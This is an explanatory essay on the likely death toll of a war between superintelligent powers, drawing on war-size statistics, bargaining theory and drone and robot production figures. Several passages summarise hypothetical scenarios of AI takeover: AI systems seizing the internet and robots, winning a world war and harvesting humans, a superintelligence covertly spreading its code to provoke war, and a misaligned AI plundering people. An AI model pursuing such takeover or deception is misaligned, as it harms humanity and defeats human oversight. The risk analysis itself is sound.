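# How destructive a war between superintelligent powers would be, and what would happen to human bystanders

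## What would a war between superintelligent powers be?

A war between superintelligent powers is a hypothetical armed conflict in which two or more parties fight mainly through artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability. Nobody has yet built such an AI. Writers on AI safety and international relations ask how many people the war would kill, how it would kill them, and whether humanity would survive. Most of the people at risk would have no part in the fighting and no say over it.

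Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, research and engineering. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe it as a way to speed up all later military invention, and compare the only country to have it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

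Politicians have begun to use "superintelligence" more loosely. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An official promise about "super intelligence" may therefore be about the kind of AI that armies already use.

### Three kinds of belligerent

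An AI power is a party able to wage war mainly through advanced AI. It may be a state that controls its AI, a smaller human group that does so (such as a company or an armed movement), or an AI system that fights for its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly sort threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the literature on AI and war deals almost entirely with great powers, with much less on civil wars, proxy wars and non-state groups.

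What happens to human bystanders depends a good deal on who is fighting. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains a short story for each kind of warring party. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories for skeptics who ask how AI could possibly kill almost everyone, and did not assign them probabilities.

In the story about states, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so each comes to see the others as expendable. Governments put AI commanders in charge of fleets of tens of millions of drones and write their "red lines" into the software. When one side crosses a red line, the other side's software retaliates automatically, and the retaliation crosses a more serious red line. Leaders who want to de-escalate look weak at home. The machines keep fighting while the people of those countries die out.

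The smaller group is a robotics company whose robots mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. The company ends up in armed conflict with governments. It secretly develops a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its staff, releases the pathogen everywhere, and offers the vaccine in exchange for safety. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months.

The last story begins when two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of humans side with them, and the AI side wins a world war that kills a large portion of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly for a while. Then the AIs finish building an economy that runs without people and harvest the living world, including humans, for materials and fuel.

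These cases are invented and don't prove what would happen, but they show that what would save bystanders differs from case to case. Under the drones, a ceasefire would have helped if anyone had still been able to order one. The company's victims needed a deal. Under the victorious AIs, the war was already over, and people's lives depended on whether the winner had any use for them.

The categories also overlap. A state can lose control of its AI during a war. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligence might send copies of its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A war that an AI had started for its own ends would then look to outsiders like an ordinary war between states.

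### What people can be in such a war

A human bystander is a person who neither fights nor directs the fighting, whichever side they live under. Anyone who does either is a combatant. Bystanders can find themselves in four quite different positions:

- A **target** is someone a belligerent wants dead or disabled, because of the work they do or because the enemy values them.
- A **hostage** is someone whose life a belligerent threatens in order to move a third party who cares about it.
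- An **asset** is someone a belligerent keeps alive because it gains from what they produce.
- An **ignored bystander** is someone whose survival plays no part in anyone's plans.

A superintelligence might still plunder people who are an asset to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that is acquisitive and misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It must choose between trading with people and stealing from them, as Viking raiders did. If people can flee to a rival, taking too much from them reduces the superintelligence's future income. Even if they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to subsist on. In the model, the superintelligence therefore takes some of what people produce and leaves them the rest. This result assumes that human output is valuable to the superintelligence.

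Rendall and colleagues illustrate the ignored bystander with an image from the physicist Stephen Hawking. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill because it is in the way, without hating ants.

People can hold more than one of these positions at once. For example, an engineer who keeps a power station running is an asset to one side, which makes them a target for the other.

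### Severity and likelihood

The severity of a war is how much death and lasting damage it causes if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. A war that nuclear deterrence makes very unlikely could still kill most of humanity if deterrence failed. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction usually combine severity with likelihood, and they also include causes other than war.

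Four levels of severity are useful to keep apart.

| Level | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | The war kills millions or billions of people | Working industry, government and trade in much of the world |
| Civilizational collapse | Most of the world loses the industry, government and trade that support large populations | A smaller population that may be able to rebuild |
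| Extinction | Every human dies | No one |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | No one, or survivors with no way back |

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a bad situation that living people can never reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A quick war that ended in such a regime might kill relatively few people and still belong in the bottom row. Critch and Tsimerman's term "omnicide" fits the scale only loosely, because it covers the killing of all or almost all humans, and a few million survivors might eventually recover.

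### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational leaders ever choose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties who must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability *p*, and A and B would lose *a* and *b* by fighting, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon finds two persuasive reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree on a share in that range. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason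 to bluff, so talking may not settle who would win. If both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. The second is that some promises cannot be trusted. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a duel, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Similarly, a rising state cannot bind itself to go easy on its rival once it is stronger, so the rival may decide to attack while it still can.

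Both problems look worse with advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals may disagree widely about who is ahead. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, puts more weight on the problem of trust and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war just before one state gets superintelligence.

In Fearon's model, *a* and *b* include only the losses that the belligerents care about. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. An AI power that needed no workers and answered to no voters could be the extreme case. If neither side minded the deaths of a billion bystanders, those deaths would not widen the range of bargains that both sides would accept.

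### The United States and China at the end of 2026

Most of these writers have in mind a rivalry between the United States and China. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility, but they think a loop in which AI helps build better AI is arguably in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the estimated chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 was 50%. Forecast dates for AGI have since moved much earlier, and many people now expect it within a decade.

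Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing it, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. They doubt that the race has begun. American politicians and technology companies talk as though it has, but China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to get there first. They also see a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either: it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. That evidence is weaker than it was in October. In the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities rent.

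Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The two countries could also go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The US and China have taken a first step toward restraint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi both want a human involved before any major military operation begins (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

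### Where the question came from

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1990) compared the AI researchers of the 1980s to the physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about a nuclear war that might kill billions. He shortened "artificial intellect" to "artilect", his word for a machine far more intelligent than people. He expected humanity to split between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would see them as a threat to human survival. He thought the conflict would become military and worldwide, but he did not yet estimate how many people would die.

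In *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript, de Garis (2001) forecast "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths, in the second half of the 21st century. He argued that Terrans, who oppose building artilects (superintelligent machines), would accept killing a few million Cosmists, who want to build them, to save the whole species. Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed, and Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. De Garis, who built artificial brains for a living and called himself a Cosmist at heart, wrote that he was the only person so far predicting such a war.

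Hugo de Garis's forecast helped to found this subject, but it describes a war between humans. In an interview, Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he rejects the idea of humans fighting machines and expects humans to fight each other over whether to build superintelligence. If the Terrans, who oppose building it, strike in time, no superintelligence will take part in the war. The forecast therefore gives little guide to how AI combatants would treat bystanders. Later writers considered conflict with the machines themselves, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who asks whether AI and humanity would go to war.

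De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths has little support. In a later conference paper with the same title, he charts 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the curve to the late 21st century without giving a formula. If the death toll grew at a constant rate from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War and kept growing at that rate until the 2080s, it would reach about 3 billion using his lower figure for the Second World War, or about 14 billion using his upper one. The 14 billion exceeds the Earth's current population. He also gives inconsistent counts of political deaths in the 20th century, about 300 million in the conference paper and about 200 million in his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He describes the weapons only as late 21st-century ones, so the forecast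 depends almost wholly on the assumption that the largest wars keep getting deadlier, which only the record of past wars can test.

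## How deadly have wars been, and who has died in them?

Most wars kill far fewer people than the famous ones. Researchers usually take their counts from Correlates of War, a dataset of wars since 1816 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Clauset, Walter and colleagues point out in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) that in this dataset the Second World War caused 16,634,907 battle deaths, while the median interstate war caused 7,900. The Second World War therefore had about 2,100 times as many battle deaths as the median war. De Garis forecasts billions of deaths by assuming that the biggest wars grow steadily, but when wars vary this much in size, a few large ones can look like a trend by chance.

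### The power law

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this idea with modern methods on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and found that it fitted well for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

Under a power law, the chance that a war causes at least *x* battle deaths is

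P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Here x_min is the size above which the rule holds, and the exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. A lower α means more giant wars. Clauset estimates that α is 1.53, give or take 0.07, and that x_min is 7,061. The size of the Second World War, 16,634,907, is about 2,356 times x_min. Raising that ratio to the power −0.53 gives 0.016, so about one in 61 wars above the threshold should be at least as large as the Second World War. The actual figure was one in 51.

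With this exponent, a war ten times larger is only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset illustrates this by supposing that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 meters. Then 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone meeting them one at a time would see so many tiny people in a row that they might conclude there were no giants.

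Other studies put the exponent for whole wars between about 1.5 and 1.7, according to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019). This difference matters a great deal for the largest wars. The table applies the formula with both exponents and the same threshold.

| Battle deaths of at least | Share of wars above the threshold, α = 1.53 | Share, α = 1.7 |
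|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 million | 7% | 3% |
| 16.6 million | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.19% | 0.025% |
| 8 billion | 0.06% | 0.006% |

The bottom row is a war with about as many battle deaths as there are people alive, and the formula still gives it a probability above zero. For any exponent below 2, the formula also implies an infinite average number of deaths per war. A real war can't kill more people than exist, so the formula must fail at some size. We can't tell from past wars what that size is, because none has come close to killing everyone.

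### Have the largest wars been getting deadlier?

Clauset used the same model to test whether chance could account for the relative quiet since the Second World War. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the actual starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. Of these histories, 62% contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11% contained a cluster of wars at least as violent as that of 1914–1939.

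So chance alone could have produced both the run of terrible wars that de Garis extended into the future and the calmer period that followed. Clauset estimates that a new interstate war begins every 1.91 years on average and that, if nothing changes, there is a 43% chance per century of one with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The calm would have to last about another hundred years to be good statistical evidence of a change. He acknowledges that the test is weak because there have been so few large wars.

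Other researchers do see a change. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, finds that wars began much less often after 1950, and that this is also true of relatively large wars. It uses a different database, Project Mars, which covers conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. The choice of data matters because Correlates of War has limited coverage outside Europe in its early decades, listing only 23 states for 1816. The dispute continues. Sixteen scholars contributed to *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), and *The Scourge of War* (2026) argues that armed conflict has been rising again around the world after a lull that ended in 2022.

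Part of the disagreement is over whether to divide deaths by population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) analyzed 570 civil and interstate wars between 1816 and 2007 both ways, estimating for each possible turning point the probability that wars above a given size made up a smaller share of all wars afterward. With raw death tolls, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37%. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 66% in 1940 and stayed above that level, and 1947 was the most likely turning point.

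The share of the world's population killed is the right measure for judging whether humanity would survive a war, and it lets us compare wars over a much longer period. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen more violent, which is implausible as a theory of what causes wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed at least 3,000 people, including both soldiers and civilians. The shares below are calculated from the paper's death tolls and population figures.

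| Conflict | Deaths, middle estimate (range) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million (36–40 million) | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million (8–36 million) | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million (15–18 million) | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million (48–85 million) | 3% |

Death tolls for ancient wars are unreliable. Historians estimated the toll of the An Lushan rebellion partly from tax censuses, but the rebellion may have killed or scattered the tax collectors, so later censuses may have missed survivors. Total death tolls also make long wars look worse than short ones. The Three Kingdoms period lasted sixty years, so its wars killed about 0.3% of humanity a year, compared with about 0.5% a year in the Second World War.

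*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Vasco Grilo, 2024) uses yearly figures from 1400 to 2000. On average, conflict killed about 0.09% of the world's population a year. The worst 132 of the 601 years account for three-quarters of the total. The share never reached 1% in any year, even though weapons improved enormously over those six centuries. This is the best evidence against de Garis's rising curve.

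### The shadow mean

The average death toll of past wars is likely to be lower than the true average. When very rare events cause most of the deaths, a sample of a few hundred conflicts will probably miss some of the worst that could have happened. Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate the true average, which they call the shadow mean.

First they rescaled every conflict to the population of 2015, so that a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths. They then faced the problem of the infinite average. The fitted curve had so fat a tail that its mean was infinite, but no war can kill more than the 7.2 billion people then alive. Their solution was to stretch the scale with the formula

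φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

where Y is the number of deaths, L is the smallest conflict they include and H is the world population. Small wars hardly move. A war that kills half of humanity, or 3.6 billion people, becomes about 5 billion on the new scale, one that kills 99% becomes about 33 billion, and one that kills everyone lies at infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve to the stretched numbers, where there was no upper limit to get in the way. Finally they converted the result back into real deaths and took the average.

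For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the ordinary mean is about 18 million deaths and the shadow mean about 37 million. Across the thresholds tested, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the ordinary mean. The tail remained fat when up to a tenth of the larger conflicts were randomly deleted, and when the analysis allowed for historians' conflicting estimates.

The method works well with unreliable records, but it provides no way to test its central assumption that the curve fitted to known wars continues up to a war that kills everyone. No observed war has reached the upper four-fifths of that range. The shadow mean is therefore a modeled quantity. It is good evidence that past averages understate how bad wars can be, but weaker evidence for any particular figure.

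### How a war becomes large

None of this explains why some wars kill thousands and others millions. Clauset and Walter's team considered whether a war might become so deadly because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. Length alone explains little of the difference. Ethiopia's war with the Oromo Liberation Front had killed an estimated 650 people after 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in battle between 1946 and 1949.

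To study escalation, Clauset and colleagues compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in wars fought between 1946 and 2008. In each further year of war, there was about a 10% chance that deaths would roughly double and a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about as likely.

The researchers then simulated civil wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and yearly multipliers from the real data. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. When the researchers instead kept the fighting in each war at its first-year level, they got too few medium-sized wars.

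Interstate wars were harder to model because the data included only 18 that lasted more than a year. The researchers used the multipliers from civil wars, made the first year 20 times as deadly, and let the fighting grow or shrink twice a year instead of once. This model reproduced the sizes of interstate wars since 1823. Other versions with escalation did too, but a version without it could not produce the largest wars. This is decent evidence that escalation makes the largest wars so large, though we can infer little from it about the exact mechanism.

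Spagat and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method, simulating wars as collections of separate clashes. In the simulations, the largest wars were those that happened to have both a great many clashes and an unusually high share of bloody ones.

Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly, but interstate wars did not. Clauset and colleagues suggest that civil wars may run short of people or recruits, or that exhaustion and foreign pressure may restrain them. Most of these limits depend on people, so they might be weak or absent in a war between AI powers that fought with machines. In the model, more chances to escalate in a year lead to a wider spread of outcomes, with more wars that die down and more that become enormous. The same logic would apply if AI commanders could escalate in hours instead of months, but there are no data on such a war.

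### Could a war kill everyone?

Stephen Clare, who has written on the risk of war between great powers, puts the chance of an extinction-level war between the early 2020s and 2100 at about 1%. His calculation begins with a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which 3 wars in 10,000 would cause at least 8 billion battle deaths. Clare doubled this to 6 in 10,000 because civilians would also die, so fewer battle deaths would be enough to cause extinction. If a war keeps starting every two years, about 38 will start in 77 years, which gives a risk of about 2.3%.

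But Clare thought it more likely that something did change after 1945. In that case, he assumed, wars would start 80% less often and be half as likely to cause extinction, which lowers the risk to about 0.2%. Weighting this view at 65% and the more pessimistic one at 35% gives an overall risk of 0.95%.

With Rani Martin, Clare later asked what might stop a war from growing that large. Political scientists had suggested that public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and that a war with enough allies, armies and fronts may become too complicated to run. They were not fully convinced by either argument. They thought the weapons available had once limited how many people a war could kill. The Paraguayan War of 1864–1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but nobody then had the means to kill all of humanity. Given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens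 and military AI, Clare and Martin could find no technological reason why a war could not cause human extinction.

Both proposed brakes seem even weaker for AI powers. A government that needs few of its citizens to fight has less to fear from their anger, and AI commanders could probably manage more fronts than human staff can. There are still commonsense objections to the idea that a war could kill everyone. Clare finds it hard to see how the Second World War could have gone on until it had killed every farmer in Australia. A critic argued that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. These are good objections to extinction by ordinary fighting, but weaker ones to extinction by a pathogen, which could keep spreading after the armies had stopped.

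In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a reply to Clare, Grilo accepts the historical data but changes the curve fitted to it. Grilo took combatant deaths for each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, assumed that combatants were half of all the dead, and fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years. A power law gave an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, close to the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. But a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case, gave a risk of exactly zero.

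The estimate is zero because Grilo's best-fitting curve stops at a maximum below the whole population. A generalized Pareto distribution can either have a maximum or go on forever, depending on one parameter. Cirillo and Taleb used the same family of curves on whole conflicts and found a tail so fat that they had to invent a way to bound it. Grilo's worst tenth contains only about 20 years, 12 of them from the two World Wars, which is very little data for deciding whether the curve has a maximum.

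Grilo's preferred estimate is the median of the results from the 100 best-fitting types of curve, about 1 in 16 trillion a year. The mean of the same 100 results is 0.13% a year, some 20 billion times as high. Clare conceded that the original 1% was probably too high, but doubted that any sensible method could give odds of about 1 in 16 trillion for a world with thousands of nuclear warheads. Grilo agreed that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, said such calculations "are fun, but they are not science."

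Clauset's conclusion seems right. Clare and Grilo broadly agree about the wars that have happened. They disagree about wars deadlier than any so far, where there are no data and the choice of curve determines the answer.

Better statistics would not solve the problem, because extrapolation assumes that future wars will come from the same process as past ones. That assumption has some support. Between 1823 and 2003 armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs, yet the overall pattern of war sizes hardly changed, which Clauset calls "a profound mystery." But nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in a war, so the wars since 1945 are evidence only of how large wars get when the most powerful weapons go unused.

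The same difficulty applies to superintelligence. A reader of Grilo's essay pointed out that cars and factory machines kill a tiny share of humanity each year, but that this doesn't show AI could never kill everyone. Grilo agreed, but thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars than past accidents are to AI. That is fair for future wars that resemble past ones. But in every war on record, people did the fighting and supplied the armies. A war between AI powers might not need people for either, so its possible severity has to be judged from what the weapons could do and what might restrain their use.

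### How many of the dead are civilians?

The Correlates of War figures cover only combatants, so subtracting them from estimates of all deaths gives a rough idea of how many other people died. About 9.3 million combatants died in the First World War, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate that 15.4 million people died in total. On those figures, around 40% of the dead were not combatants, or between 37% and 50% across their range of totals. For the Second World War, the same calculation gives 77%, with a range of 66% to 80%.

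These percentages are approximate, because some of the totals include deaths from famine and disease, and prisoners of war who died in captivity may be counted as civilians. Even so, the change between the two wars is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

*The "Urban Legend" of Civilian Casualty Rates in War* (2010) describes an article in the journal *Survival* in which the scholar Adam Roberts traced the common belief that 80% to 90% of those killed in modern wars are civilians to a few statements in a small number of influential publications. One was a 1991 report from Uppsala University, in which nine out of ten "victims" were civilians, but the victims included people driven from their homes as well as the dead. Roberts found that even the *British Medical Journal* had repeated the claim without evidence. Many people also believe that the civilian share has kept rising,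 and Peace Palace Library's *The Body Counts* describes a broad consensus that the ratio of civilian to military casualties has risen dramatically since the early 20th century.

The Second World War is also evidence against 90% as a general rule, which would mean nine dead civilians for every dead soldier. That war included the Holocaust, the bombing of cities and several famines, but even with the highest estimate of its total deaths, civilians made up about 80%. Some wars and massacres have certainly had a higher civilian share. For wars in general, researchers often assume about one civilian death for each battle death, or 50%, though the share varies widely from war to war. Grilo used 50% as a central assumption and 10% and 90% as the extremes.

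It is hard to say whether the civilian share of war deaths has risen over the longer run, partly because people used not to count civilian deaths. Concern for these deaths was hardly visible until the end of the 19th century, according to Jewell in the journal *Social Science History*. Earlier chroniclers had less reason to record dead villagers than dead soldiers, so some of the apparent increase may come from better records. Civilian deaths now get more attention. In July 2008, for example, American aircraft bombed a double wedding party in Afghanistan and killed 47 civilians, including both brides. That attack and others like it led the United States to change its rules on the use of force.

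Current monitoring does not produce a single worldwide percentage for civilian deaths either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which tracks organized violence worldwide, includes civilians who die in the crossfire in its battle deaths and counts deliberate killings of civilians separately. United Nations monitors count the civilian deaths they can verify in particular conflicts, but they don't count soldiers in the same way. Dividing a UN figure by a UCDP one would therefore mix different wars and different standards of proof. Any worldwide percentage would also depend heavily on which wars were going on. Most of the dead are soldiers in Ukraine, where two large armies face each other along a front, but most are civilians in Gaza, so an average of the two would not describe either war.

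The civilian share also depends on whether the count includes indirect deaths, from causes such as hunger and untreated disease. Most of these deaths are of civilians, so including them can make the civilian share much higher than it is among people killed by weapons. The 90% figure may be about right for some wars if indirect deaths are included, so anyone who quotes it should say which deaths it covers.

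In a war between AI powers, the civilian share of deaths could become useless as a measure of harm to bystanders. It also depends on how many soldiers die, and machines might replace most of the soldiers. If a war killed 10,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians, the civilian share would be 50%. If robots replaced the soldiers and the same 10,000 civilians died, it would be 100%, even though half as many people had died.

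## How could AI multiply the means of destruction?

Shortages of recruits, arms workers, or money have usually limited large wars. New weapons took years to develop, and leaders had to consider how many dead soldiers their people would accept. AI could loosen all of these limits, some much more than others.

### What has held wars back

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still steered most of the drones over Ukraine, and that the drones did not really work together. He thinks armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software might be able to direct 10,000 drones at once, though he expects this change to take decades. The Pentagon is already preparing for more automated fighting and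 plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Factory labor limits production because a country can't manufacture workers as it can machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that capable AI would remove this limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Cheaper labor would also make military budgets go further. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that Russia has budgeted that sum for 2027. (A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target.) If robots did most of the work, the same $12 billion would buy more weapons.

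Development time would probably shrink less, because engineers have to test physical things. Wartime Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to making thousands a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. In peacetime, a new weapon can take 15 years to reach mass production. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin (2024) imagines AI cutting this to one year for drone swarms and the automated factories that make them.

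The last limit is political. A government that loses 10,000 drones has no dead soldiers to account for, so it may fight for longer than it would with human soldiers. Using robots protects a government's own soldiers, but the people who live where the robots are sent are still in danger.

### Robots that build weapons

Factories already use robots to make weapons and other goods. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* describes robot arms that typically move along six axes instead of three, use cameras to guide themselves, and cost far less than they used to. Manufacturers once designed each robot for a single job, but can now often give it a new one by changing its code. In wartime this flexibility could matter more than the lower price, since a government could switch a phone factory to making drones with much less retooling.

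The world still has few robots that could replace a factory worker. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that about 570,000 robot arms were made in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids. Robot arm output doubles only about every eight years. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because they can't yet do much useful work.

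Drones are different because factories already make them by the million. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Estimates for Ukraine vary widely. In June 2026, a senior defense ministry official complained that 4 million drones a year was not nearly enough, Korshak (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*. Six weeks later, Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that, according to Zelensky, Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million. Zelensky's figure is well over half of the estimated world total for 2025, so it may reflect capacity rather than actual output.

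Most of these are small, short-range machines. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, and plans to make 1,000 a day (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month, apparently also long-range, or roughly 120,000 a year (NV, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, gives a similar Ukrainian estimate of more than 100,000 for Russia's 2026 order. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia hopes to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses with that order.

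In November 2025, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million drones a year, and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year, but wanted at least a million over the next two to three years.

So it is now plausible that states could manufacture the fleets of tens of millions of drones in Critch and Tsimerman's story about warring states, but those fleets would not necessarily kill millions of people. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones, and their war has killed far fewer people than the number of drones they have made. Many drones crash, miss or lose their signal, and others hit vehicles or buildings.

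Output could still rise very quickly. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter plane production, which had been growing 1.25-fold a year, grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew 4.47-fold a year, doubling in less than six months. If demand for robots surged in the same way at the end of 2027, they think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. They call 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible.

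American factories reached those wartime rates partly by switching from cars to weapons. Once every suitable factory has switched, further growth depends on how fast a country can build new ones.

### Robots that build factories and more robots

Building many more factories today would be pointless, because nobody would be free to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder considers an economy in which AI can do any job a person can, including operating machines. Such an economy could make its own workers and so put most of its output into expanding.

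To estimate how fast it would grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s, and American military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. In its usual form, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

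x = Ax + gBx

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output, *A* lists what the industries use up per unit of output, and *B* lists the machines and buildings they need per unit. For example, suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and repairs and needs equipment worth 87 cents. That leaves 60 cents to invest, so *g* is 0.60 / 0.87, or about 0.69. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, which is also about 0.69, divided by *g*, so this economy doubles in about one year.

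Binder gets a similar answer from the real tables. A fully automated American economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If it also gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

The next table applies both doubling times to a country that starts with a fully automated arms industry making 1 million drones a year. Annual output after *t* years is 1 million × 2^(t/T), where *T* is the doubling time.

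| Doubling time | Yearly output after 2 years | Total built in those 2 years | Yearly output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Two years | 2 million | 2.9 million | 32 million |
| One year | 4 million | 4.3 million | about 1 billion |

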